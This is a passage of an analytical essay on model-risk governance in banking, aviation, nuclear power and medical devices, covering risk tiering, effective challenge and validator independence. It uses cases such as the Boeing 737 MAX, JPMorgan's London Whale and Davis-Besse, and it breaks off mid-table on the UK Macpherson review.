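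Aviation has a much better documented case in the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a flight-control function called MCAS that could push the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. It had tested this in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. MCAS activated on bad sensor data before both of the crashes that killed 346 people and led to the aircraft's grounding.

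Meeting more DO-178C objectives would probably not have prevented this, because the software did what its requirements specified. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C depends on a separate safety process and on correct system requirements. If that process underestimates the severity of a failure, the developer can meet every objective at the resulting level and still produce a dangerous system.

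Letting the regulator assign the class removes one incentive for error, but a correctly classified product may still not get the review its class requires. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA had cleared 228 submissions for Class III devices from 2003 to 2007 through the lighter process meant for lower classes. Congress had allowed this temporarily for device types that were on the market before the 1976 law, but more than 30 years later the exception still applied to some of them. These included metal-on-metal hip implants, for which the FDA required full approval only in 2016, after large recalls.

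*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), by Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most serious. Of these, 80 involved devices that had gone through the lighter process and 21 involved devices with full approval. These counts alone do not show widespread under-classification, because far more devices go through the lighter process. In GAO's figures, clearances for Class I and II devices outnumbered full approvals by about 14 to one, even counting approved changes to existing devices as full approvals. The ratio among the serious recalls was only about four to one. Serious recalls were therefore more common per authorisation among fully approved devices, as one would expect if the classes roughly track risk. The 80 recalls still matter to patients, and they show the effect of exposure, which device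 classes do not account for.

One remedy is to decide the easiest cases in advance instead of leaving them to the people doing the sorting. The industry research institute EPRI has proposed ten criteria, based on decades of experience, for nuclear components that mainly hold pressure, such as pipes. Components that meet the criteria go in the high category automatically, and the operator then searches its own plant for others that belong there. Governments can also fix the cutoffs. Özcan finds in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies commonly define acceptable levels of risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. A US bank, by contrast, sets its own cutoffs for materiality.

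Di Francesco and colleagues would rather calculate the risk than rank it. They define model risk as the expected impact of using a model, which for a list of possible situations *s* and outputs *o* is:

*R* = Σ Pr(*s*) × Pr(*o* given *s*) × *I*(*s*, *o*)

Here *I* is the impact of getting output *o* in situation *s*, including any benefit. The paper's example is a neural network that reads X-rays of welds, which a human inspector does for £350 per image. In a test, the network passed two of 64 cracked welds as sound. Under the paper's assumptions, an unrepaired crack costs about £49,000 on average, so the misses cost roughly £1,500 when averaged over all the cracked welds tested. But most welds are sound, and for those the network saves the inspector's fee.

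The best choice therefore depends on the site. The researchers also considered a mixed approach, in which an inspector looks only at welds that the network flags as seriously damaged. If cracks are the only defect, this is better than inspecting every weld by hand when more than 87.2% of the welds are sound. A single tier for the network would hide the fact that it would be worth using at a site where 90% of welds are sound but not at one where 80% are, even though its accuracy and the severity of a crack are the same at both.

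Such a calculation needs a test record and a price for each failure, and many new systems have neither. Fry argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty, meaning nobody can calculate the probability or impact of their harms, so sorting these technologies by risk gives a false sense of order. Ranking by severity avoids part of this objection because it doesn't require a probability. But somebody still has to imagine the failure correctly, which Boeing failed to do with MCAS.

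### Many small risks

A tiering scheme usually classifies items one at a time, so a large risk made up of small ones can go unnoticed. Suppose a bank closely scrutinizes only models that could lose it more than $5 million, and 300 models below that line use data from the same supplier. If an error in the data costs the bank $200,000 per model, it loses $60 million in total.

Bank supervisors' advice to assess aggregate risk applies here too. The PRA also expects firms to guard against small recalibrations that add up to a large, untested change in a model's output. Both measures are sensible, provided the bank records the inputs of its low-tier models, which it has the least reason to document well.

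The nuclear rule is more demanding. Operators have to sort whole systems, not selected components, and consider whether a common cause could disable several parts. They also have to show that relaxing the treatment of all RISC-3 parts would only slightly increase the risk of core damage or a large early release of radiation. The industry guidance suggests testing this by raising the assumed failure rates of all the low-significance parts at once, typically by a factor of three to five. If two backup valves both have to fail before anything happens, making each five times as likely to fail makes the double failure 25 times as likely. Raising the rate for one valve at a time would show only a fivefold increase.

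A bank could borrow this test fairly easily by assuming that all its low-tier models were wrong by 10% in the same direction and adding up the losses. SR 26-2 allows this but does not suggest it.

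## Effective challenge

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC made "effective challenge" a guiding principle of SR 11-7. They defined it as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes". A bank can record a flawed model in its inventory, put it in the top tier and still keep using it, so somebody has to find the flaw, object to it and get others to act.

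### Incentives, competence and influence

A rough calculation shows why the agencies asked for incentives, competence and influence together:

chance of a fix = chance that the reviewer finds the flaw × chance that the reviewer reports it × chance that managers act

Competence mostly determines whether the reviewer finds a flaw, while incentives mostly determine whether the reviewer reports it and influence whether managers act on the report. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the bank fixes about 73% of flaws. If one step's success rate drops to 10%, the bank fixes about 8%, and perfecting the other two steps would raise that only to 10%. The three factors affect each other, because reviewers whom managers ignore have less reason to look hard.

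Suppose a bank builds a model to price loans to small businesses, and the developers test it only on years when the economy grew.

- **Incentives missing.** The reviewer is a good statistician with the authority to block the model, but her bonus depends on how much the bank lends. She notices the gap in the test data and approves the model anyway. To prevent this, the agencies recommended separating reviewers from developers, tying reviewers' pay to the quality of their validations, and building a culture that encourages questioning.
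- **Competence missing.** The reviewer has nothing to gain from approval and the board backs him, but he knows little about statistics or lending. He checks that every form has a signature and never asks which years the data cover. The agencies wanted reviewers to know the line of business as well as the mathematics.
- **Influence missing.** A capable and disinterested reviewer objects in writing. The head of lending replies that a recession is unlikely and launches the model. The agencies recommended giving validators explicit authority to take findings to higher levels. They also wanted banks to withhold or tightly restrict a model with significant deficiencies, and to reject one that nobody could repair.

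The people who use a model can also challenge it, but the agencies warned that their challenges tend to be one-sided. A trader whose limits depend on a risk model will complain when the model overstates his risk but has little reason to when it understates it.

### The 2026 wording

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies kept effective challenge but reworded its conditions. Challengers now need appropriate expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The competence and influence conditions are almost unchanged, but independence has replaced incentives. The agencies no longer mention reviewers' pay, and they refer to misaligned incentives only as an example of a conflict of interest between reporting lines. They also dropped the warning about one-sided users and now explicitly extend challenge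 to a model's whole life.

Independence and incentives overlap but are different. In 2011 the agencies wrote that independence was "not an end in itself" and was useful because it helped to align incentives. A reviewer in a separate department may still lose money or a promotion by saying no, for instance if the heads of the business lines sit on the committee that promotes her. A bank that reads SR 26-2 carefully would probably ask whether her independence is "sufficient", but a quick reading could lead it to check only that she works in a separate department.

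Leaving pay out of SR 26-2 may make little practical difference. Neither text was binding, and in 2010 the agencies had issued separate guidance on incentive pay that covered risk and control staff. SR 26-2 is less than eight months old, so there is no evidence yet that banks have changed how they pay reviewers. Still, the omission seems strange, because pay is one of the few parts of effective challenge that an examiner can look up.

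### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase approved the model with the faulty spreadsheet formula in 2012 even though it had a model review group and a policy requiring approval of new models, and its supervisors had issued SR 11-7 nine months earlier. The error contributed to the bank's "London Whale" losses, named after other traders' nickname for a member of its London team. The team worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The CIO measured its risk with value-at-risk (VaR), here an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20.

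The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that the new VaR model originated with a trader who thought the existing one overstated his portfolio's risk. The man who built it had never developed a VaR model before, and he reported to the trading side of the office. The trader was a user challenging a model for overstating his risk, and the agencies had warned about user challenges in that direction.

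In January 2012 the CIO's rising VaR pushed the bank over its $125 million limit. Senior managers raised the limit temporarily, and people in the CIO pressed the model review group to finish its work. The reviewers still found the spreadsheet calculations "error prone", as CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported. Staff had to fill in the figures manually, according to the appendix quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The group accepted limited back-testing, which compares a model's past predictions with what happened, after the CIO said it lacked the data for more.

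The review group approved the model at the end of January on the understanding that the CIO would automate the calculation. The CIO never did, and the group did not follow up. The task force found some evidence that the pressure had sped up the review and might have made the reviewers more willing to overlook operational flaws.

The bank and the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which reported in March 2013, published these figures:

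| Measure | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| CIO's VaR under the old and new models, late January | $132 million and $66 million | Senate |
| CIO's average VaR for the first quarter, as published in April | $67 million | JPMorgan |
| The same average after the bank went back to the old model in May | $129 million | JPMorgan |
| Net size of the credit portfolio at the start and end of the quarter | $51 billion and $157 billion | Senate |
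| Breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels, January to April | More than 330 | Senate |
| Total loss | At least $6.2 billion | Senate |

Competence failed only in part. The reviewers recognized the spreadsheets' weaknesses, although the task force thought they had not questioned the model's assumptions enough. The group had formal influence because it could have withheld approval, but it approved the model in return for a promise and did not check whether the CIO kept it.

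The evidence on incentives is less direct. Some of the CIO's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices, according to CFO, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. The bank's report discussed pay in relation to the traders. In a passage in The Fiscal Times' *The Dangerous Fallacy in JPMorgan’s ‘Whale’ Report*, the task force stressed that staff winding down a portfolio need to know the bank will pay them fairly for "effective risk management". Neither that passage nor the reported findings on the review group show that the group's members stood to gain from approving the model.

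Another of the bank's models had given a better warning, estimating that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The Senate investigators found that the CIO's senior market risk officer had dismissed this result as "garbage". People in the CIO thus challenged two models that produced high estimates of their risk, while the model that produced a low estimate was accepted.

Rejecting the new VaR model might not have prevented the losses. Managers had already raised one limit and let the office breach others hundreds of times, so they might have raised the VaR limit again. But they would have had to do so openly and repeatedly, while seeing a VaR figure twice as large as the new model's. JPMorgan called the office's judgment, execution and escalation in the first quarter "poor" in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012). In January 2013, the OCC ordered the bank to improve its controls,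 including model risk management.

SR 26-2 would give a bank in the same position today somewhat more leeway. The agencies give "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason to use a model before validation is complete, with suitable controls and extra attention to the model's limitations. Staff in the CIO could have described a breached risk limit as such a need.

### Who challenges whom elsewhere

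Medicine, aviation and nuclear power do not use "effective challenge" as a general term for reviewing models, but all three have ways for someone to object.

| Arrangement | Who challenges whom | About what | Can the challenger force a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank validation | Validators challenge developers and users | A model | Only if the bank gives them a veto |
| Nuclear quality assurance | The operator's quality staff challenge its engineers and managers | Safety-related work, including calculations | Partly; they can escalate, and some can stop work |
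| Differing professional opinion | NRC employees challenge the agency's management | An established agency position | No; a senior manager decides |
| Questioning attitude | Anyone at a plant challenges colleagues or their own assumptions | Conditions and activities at the plant | Not by itself |
| Crew resource management | Junior crew challenge the captain | The conduct of a flight | Usually no, though either pilot can often call off a landing |
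| FDA advisory committee | Outside experts challenge a company's evidence and the FDA's reading of it | Usually a product | No; the committee advises |
| FDA internal dispute | FDA scientists challenge their superiors | A scientific or regulatory decision | No; a senior official decides |

The closest equivalent is an old NRC rule on quality assurance, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50. An operator must give its quality assurance staff "sufficient authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that these are carried out. The staff must also be sufficiently independent from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety, and the operator must train people whose work affects quality. The rule covers influence, competence and much of incentives, and unlike SR 11-7, it is binding. The duty to verify solutions would have been especially useful to JPMorgan's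 reviewers.

Under the NRC's procedure for differing professional opinions, an employee who thinks one of the agency's established positions is wrong can submit a written opinion. A panel reviews it and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The panel normally includes a member from a list the employee proposes, and the employee can appeal the decision to a higher official. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that because of new evidence about nearby earthquake faults, the plant should shut down until its operator showed that the plant met its licence. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014.

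Peck's loss doesn't prove that the procedure failed, because the panel may have been right, and effective challenge requires only "appropriate" changes. He did get a reasoned answer from people who had not made the original decision. The procedure is weaker on incentives, since some employees who had raised differing views reported reprisals in an internal NRC study in 2018.

The "questioning attitude" is less formal. The NRC listed it in a 2011 policy statement as one of nine traits of a good safety culture. It means that people avoid complacency and continually challenge existing conditions to find discrepancies. The statement is not a regulation, and the trait comes with no procedure or power. A technician with this attitude might ask why a filter keeps clogging, but the response depends on who hears the question.

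Aviation developed crew resource management because junior crew often saw a danger but failed to get the captain to respond. In December 1978, a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour dealing with a landing gear problem. His crew mentioned the fuel but did not get him to understand how little was left. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. United began a training programme in 1981, and the FAA later made such training compulsory for airlines. Crews practise stating a concern plainly, proposing an action and repeating themselves more firmly if nobody responds, and captains practise inviting objections.

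The captain has the final say by law, so the training works mostly on incentives and influence. It treats speaking up as an expected part of the job and ignoring a colleague as a fault. A first officer also challenges a decision within seconds or minutes, while a bank validator may spend weeks on a model before anyone uses it.

FDA advisory committees have plenty of competence, some independence and no formal power. The agency chooses the questions they vote on and the members, who are mostly outside scientists and doctors. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found in 2019 that the FDA had disagreed with about 22% of the recommendations that its committees on human drugs made from 2008 to 2015. The agency was more restrictive than the committee in about three-quarters of those disagreements, but it can also be less restrictive. In November 2020, ten members of a committee voted against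 accepting one trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as primary evidence that it worked, none voted in favor and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug seven months later on different grounds, and three committee members resigned.

FDA scientists can take a dispute up the management chain and then to an agency-level board, which mainly examines whether the process was fair. In 2016, Janet Woodcock, head of the drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen for a rare muscle disease. Ellis Unger, a senior drug reviewer, took his objection through this process, arguing that the evidence did not show a likely benefit. The commissioner deferred to Woodcock, and the approval stood. Unger was competent and willing to object, but he was challenging the person who had the authority to decide.

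### Culture and the right to stop

Company scandals give some support to the view that effective challenge is a culture, which no rule can transfer. Hill and Shapira (2025) trace Wells Fargo's fraudulent accounts, Volkswagen's emissions cheating and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to flawed culture. They write that companies of this kind have well-funded compliance programmes and well-constituted boards. But these companies all failed, and it is easy to find a bad culture after a disaster. A fair test would also count companies with similar cultures and no scandal.

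The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is stronger evidence because the rules there were good. Appendix B applied, and the NRC could order a shutdown. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted a shutdown order over possible cracks in the reactor's lid, then agreed to let the plant run until February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold in the coolant. Plant staff had seen signs of the leak for years and treated them as routine. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the operator the cost.

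Crew resource management suggests that the cultural view is overstated, because a rule can change a culture somewhat. Airlines turned a vague ideal into specific behaviour that instructors could teach and check, and regulators then required the training. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001 and found that the training generally improved learning and behaviour, though they could not establish an effect on accidents. Robert Helmreich and colleagues had reported in 1999 that American courses did not work as well in countries where juniors defer more to their superiors, so the training has to fit the people receiving it.

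A competing view is that effective challenge transfers wherever someone has the right to stop use. The best example is Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer who received an application in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide. She kept asking for better safety data, which prevented the drug from going on sale. The manufacturer complained repeatedly to her superiors, but they backed her. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. Unger and Peck did not have the right to stop use and could only try to persuade the people who had it.

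People who have the right to stop something often don't use it. JPMorgan's review group and the NRC at Davis-Besse both had this right and didn't use it. Most airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, and often let either pilot make that decision. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation has found that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches. Most of these end safely, which probably teaches pilots that stopping is unnecessary. Challenge can also work without a right to stop, since the FDA usually follows the advice of committees that don't have one.

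Of the two views, the one about the right to stop is more useful to a regulator, as long as it does not treat that right as sufficient. A regulator can grant the right in a one-sentence rule. It is harder to ensure that reviewers lose less by using it than by staying silent, which is why pay, protection from reprisals and support from senior managers matter.

A regulator can also check whether reviewers challenge models in practice. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. A group that has never rejected a model isn't necessarily weak, because it might work with excellent developers. A bank could test its reviewers by planting a known error in a model and seeing whether they catch it, report it and get it corrected.

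## Independence of validation

In a bank, effective challenge happens mostly during model validation, and validators need some independence from the people who built the model. How much independence they need depends on what they are checking, which varies with what "validation" means in their field.

### Five meanings of one word

In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC defined validation as work "intended to verify that models are performing as expected", given what the bank designed them to do and how it uses them. A full validation consisted of judging whether the design was sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its outputs with what later happened. SR 26-2 has a similar definition.

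Engineers use "verify" and "validate" for two separate checks. In a set of FDA training slides, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, Tartal sums up verification of a medical device as "I made the device correctly" and validation as "I made the correct device". One example in the slides is a portable device for rescuers at sea. Engineers verify it by checking that it fits into a standard Coast Guard emergency bag. To validate it, they put production units into bags that crews actually carry, and the crews report that they hardly notice the weight.

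For engineering simulations, the FDA uses "verification" and "validation" as the mechanical engineers' standard V&V 40 does. Validation here means checking whether the model is "an accurate representation of the real world", as a senior scientist put it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), an FDA webinar on its simulation guidance.

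In ARP4754, the industry guidelines for developing aircraft systems, validation means determining that the requirements are correct and complete. Testing the finished system against those requirements is called verification.

In machine learning, validation usually means tuning, in which developers hold back some data, try many versions of a model on it and keep the best one. The winning score then overstates that version's accuracy. Suppose an engineer trains 100 versions that are each right 80% of the time, and tests them all on the same 400 held-back cases. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or two percentage points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best will score about 85%, five points above its true accuracy.

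| Field | Question that validation answers | When |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Does the model perform as expected for its use? | Normally before first use, then throughout its use |
| Medical devices | Does the device meet the needs of its intended use? | Before release, and after some design changes |
| Engineering simulation | Does the model represent the real world accurately? | Before anyone relies on its results |
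| Aircraft development | Are the requirements correct and complete? | Mostly before anyone builds the system |
| Machine learning | Which version works best on held-back data? | During development |

Suppose a company makes software that estimates the oxygen left in a cylinder and sounds a warning when 15 minutes remain. It sells one version to patients at home and another for sick passengers on airliners. For the home version, the company gives finished units to patients and finds that 15 minutes is long enough to change a cylinder. Its file for the FDA records the warning as validated. For the airliner version, engineers work out how long a plane may take to land, raise the figure to 40 minutes and record the new requirement as validated. They can do this before anyone has written the software. An FDA reviewer who read "validated" in the aviation file might assume somebody had tried out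 the warning, when the engineers had checked only the 40-minute figure.

The FDA has warned about this kind of confusion at least twice. Its 2025 draft on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, notes that AI developers often use "validation" for tuning, and asks companies to call that work "development" instead in their submissions. In the webinar, the FDA scientist warned that verification and validation mean something different for simulations than for software and for processes. The agency itself therefore uses at least two official meanings of "validation".

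The FDA has not yet finished the draft, although Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The agency will have to update the definition of validation it cites, because a new quality rule replaced that part of the regulations on 2 February 2026. The FDA announced the new rule in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), where it also decided against separate definitions of "design validation" and "process validation" because it considered those ideas covered by other terms in the international standards it was adopting. Quality engineers who know those standards well probably don't need the separate definitions, but an AI developer new to medical devices will have less guidance without them.

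Bank supervisors made the same distinction without commenting on the two meanings of "validation". In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC treated tests on held-back data as an important part of developing a model, but no substitute for back-testing on a period that the developers had not used. If a vendor told a bank that its model was "validated", meaning tuned, the bank's own validators would still have to test it.

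### How far the checker stands from the builder

A company can separate the people who check from the people who build in five ways, each of which guards against something different:

- **Another person** may notice a slip that the author reads straight past.
- **Another reporting line** stops the builder's manager from overruling the checker.
- **Another budget** stops a late project from saving money on the check.
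- **Another organisation** employs people whose careers do not depend on the builder's success.
- **The state** has no product to sell and can refuse permission.

These do not always come in order. A private auditor belongs to another organisation but may live on fees from the company it audits.

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, defines three of these separations. Technical independence means that the checkers form their own understanding of the problem and had no part in developing the system. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation, which may be part of the same company, decides what to examine and how, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the budget for checking, so that nobody can divert the money partway through. The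 NRC accepts the standard for software in reactor safety systems, with some conditions of its own.

The legal minimum for independence is much lower for other nuclear design work. Under Appendix B, the NRC's quality assurance rule, people other than the original designers must verify a design, but they may come from the same organisation. They can review the design, repeat the calculation by a simpler method or run tests. NQA-1, the industry standard that most US operators follow, even lets the designer's supervisor verify the design in limited circumstances, such as when nobody else in the organisation is competent to do it.

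Aviation requires more independent verification as the stakes rise. Under DO-178C, verification is independent if a software tool or someone other than the item's developer carries it out. A project must meet 30 of 71 objectives with independence at Level A, the highest level, 18 of 69 at Level B, five of 62 at Level C and two of 26 at Level D. At Levels C and D, the independent objectives all concern quality assurance, which checks that the developers followed their own plans and standards. A programmer working on Level C software may therefore review her own code, as long as someone else confirms that the review took place.

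Banking regulators have loosened the requirement for independent validation, though less than it first appears. In 2000, if a small bank could not manage an independent review, the OCC wanted its senior managers to approve the models used for pricing and risk limits. In SR 11-7, the agencies generally wanted validators to have no stake in the result, but wrote that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". They also let developers and users do some validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks.

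SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve and the other agencies, states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". It no longer says that validators should generally be different people from the developers. Effective challenge still calls for "sufficient independence", so a bank that let developers approve their own models would have trouble justifying this under the guidance. But a bank that moved its validators into the department that builds the models could cite the new sentence on organizational structure in its defence.

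Medicine has moved the same way. Until February 2026, FDA rules required every review of a device's design to include at least one person without direct responsibility for the stage under review. The new rule adopts an international standard that requires representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, but does not require any of them to be independent. When commenters asked about the missing requirement, the FDA replied that manufacturers needed flexibility to balance their staffing against "the important contribution of independent review". Tartal calls for "an appropriate team" in the slides. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's memo *FDA Final Rule Harmonizes Medical Device Quality System Regulation with International Standard*, independent reviewers are "strongly encouraged" under the new rule.

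This matters less for the riskiest devices, because the FDA examines the evidence itself before they go on sale. In the European Union, notified bodies do that work. They are mostly private companies designated by national authorities, and the manufacturer chooses and pays the one that assesses its device. The weakness of this arrangement became clear in 2010, when French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system for years. It announced its visits in advance, and the company's staff hid the silicone before the auditors arrived.

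Under the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, manufacturers still choose and pay the notified bodies that assess them. But these bodies must make unannounced visits, cannot tie assessors' pay to the results, and generally cannot send the same lead auditor to a manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

| Rule | Separation it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011 to 2026) | Generally, other people with no stake in the result | Reporting line and budget |
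| SR 26-2 | "Sufficient independence" for effective challenge | Whether validators must be other people |
| DO-178C | Another person or a tool, for two to 30 objectives | Budget, and most reporting lines |
| Appendix B, design verification | Another person | The checker may share the designer's manager |
| IEEE 1012, in its strictest form | Other people, management and budget | The checkers may work for the same company |
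| FDA design review before February 2026 | One reviewer without direct responsibility | Everything else |
| FDA design review since then | None stated | Who, if anyone, is independent |
| EU notified body | Another organisation | The manufacturer chooses it and pays |

The documents in the two banking rows are guidance, and DO-178C and IEEE 1012 bind a company only once it has committed to follow them. The nuclear rule requires only that somebody else do the checking, but it is firmer than bank supervisors' more elaborate guidance on independence.

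### The Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, the FAA has relied on employees of aircraft manufacturers to act on its behalf while the companies pay their salaries. Under its older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers and dealt with each one directly. In 2009 it gave Boeing an organisation designation authorization (ODA), under which the company selected and managed the engineers itself. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually held this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had just over 40 staff.

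Early in the 737 MAX programme, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. These included the plan that covered MCAS, the flight-control function involved in both crashes.

The official inquiries agreed that something had gone wrong with this arrangement but differed over how much. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's authorised engineers. It also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Three months later, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary called delegation an appropriate and effective tool.

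The House transportation committee gave the most detail in its final report of September 2020. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised engineers who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff feared that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it outside the company as part of an existing system. An authorised engineer, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed to this.

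In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS, and judged the result catastrophic. FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would react in about four seconds. Several authorised engineers knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. This was a failure of validation in aviation's sense, because the requirements rested on an assumption about pilots that Boeing had reason to doubt.

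How much the pressure contributed to the crashes is less clear. No inquiry showed that an engineer had approved MCAS against their own judgement because a manager insisted. Some engineers may have shared their colleagues' view that pilots would cope. Pressure would explain the silence about the simulator test, but so would a team's ordinary tendency to believe in its own design, which a separate reporting line does less to correct.

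Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now approves each new authorised engineer and assigns its own advisers to them, and the engineers can talk to FAA staff directly. Supervisors who harass or threaten them, or give them conflicting duties, face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA also may not delegate certain findings on airliners until it has itself reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave, which directly addresses the failure in the simulator test.

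Congress left the engineers on Boeing's payroll. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the same act reported that Boeing had reduced opportunities for interference by changing the unit's reporting line, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the ranking that decides who loses work first in a downturn.

### Independence and knowledge

A validator that is more independent of the developer usually knows less about the system. The FAA was independent of Boeing, but when Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change, according to the inspector general. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to take back all the certification work it had delegated. Even then, many of the new staff would have had to learn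 the design from Boeing.

The best evidence for financial independence comes from outside the four sectors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the pollution standard, and the plants cut their emissions. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditors. It is still evidence against any system in which companies pick and pay their own checkers, as they do with Europe's notified bodies.

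However, *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy, 2004) found that fraud in company accounts was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no evidence that it became more likely in long relationships. A new auditor is less familiar with the client's business and may not know where to look. The finding is weaker than the one from Gujarat, because companies with something to hide may also change auditors more often. But it suggests that rotating a lead auditor after three years, as the EU does, has a drawback.

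Independence also gives only limited protection against people making the same mistake. In 2000 the OCC suggested that a bank could test a simple model by having someone else build an identical one, since two people would be very unlikely to make identical errors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested a similar assumption in 1986 by having 27 programmers at two universities write the same program separately, then running every version on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, many more than independent errors would have produced. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult. The OCC's method would catch most typing errors in a spreadsheet but would be less reliable for a subtle mistake in the underlying theory.

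Some methods provide independence without moving anyone to another department. According to the regulatory software company RegDesk, the FDA's simulation guidance recommends that when a company plans new tests to validate a model, the analysts running the simulation should not see the test data first. This prevents them from adjusting the model to fit the data, even unintentionally. Even a company with three engineers can do this, and the person who knows the simulation best can still run it.

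*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC), describes testing an AI system on data independent of its training data. The paper also notes that some systems act too quickly for a person to check each output. The operator then has to rely on the AI working properly or on other, more robust equipment to contain its failures. A simple device that shuts down a pump when the temperature passes a fixed limit is also an independent check, and it can't be pressured as a human reviewer can.

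Blinding and separate data work well when validation means comparing a model with measurements. They would not have helped with MCAS, because comparing the software with its requirements would have shown that it worked. Somebody had to ask whether pilots would react in four seconds, and be willing to report an unwelcome answer. Boeing's own engineers, who had the simulator result, were best placed to do this. Moving this kind of check to outsiders helps only if insiders are required to share what they know.

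The agencies' sentence about rigour and structure in SR 26-2 is half right. Separate validators can still do poor work, as when JPMorgan's separate model review group approved a faulty risk model in 2012. But an examiner can see from an organisation chart whether validators report to developers, while judging rigour means redoing part of the validation. If a bank has no separate validators, an examiner will find it much harder to tell whether its validation is sound.

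## British government models and the bank definitions

Soon after SR 11-7 appeared in 2011, the British government adopted parts of its vocabulary, although it has no examiners to inspect departments' models as a bank supervisor would. Readers can trace the wording through published documents, and the public spending auditor later checked what departments had done.

### The rail franchise

In August 2012 the Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin Trains to run the West Coast main line. Each bidder had to promise a subordinated loan from its parent company in case the train operator's revenue fell short, and riskier bids needed larger loans. Officials calculated the loans with a spreadsheet that the department had built for another purpose. They mixed up figures that allowed for inflation with figures that did not, so they asked FirstGroup for a smaller loan than its bid required.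 Virgin went to court, and on 3 October the department cancelled the competition, which cost taxpayers tens of millions of pounds.

Besides the problem with the spreadsheet, an inquiry led by the businessman Sam Laidlaw criticised unclear responsibilities and missed chances to report concerns. Staff said colleagues had reviewed the model several times, but the inquiry found no documents describing these reviews and no record of an audit.

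Nine days after the cancellation, the heads of the civil service asked Nick Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review how departments checked their models.

### A definition with one word changed

The final report, HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), is usually called the Macpherson review. It defines a model in almost the same words that the Federal Reserve and OCC had used two years earlier:

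| Part of the definition | SR 11-7 (2011) | Macpherson review (2013) |
|---|---|---|
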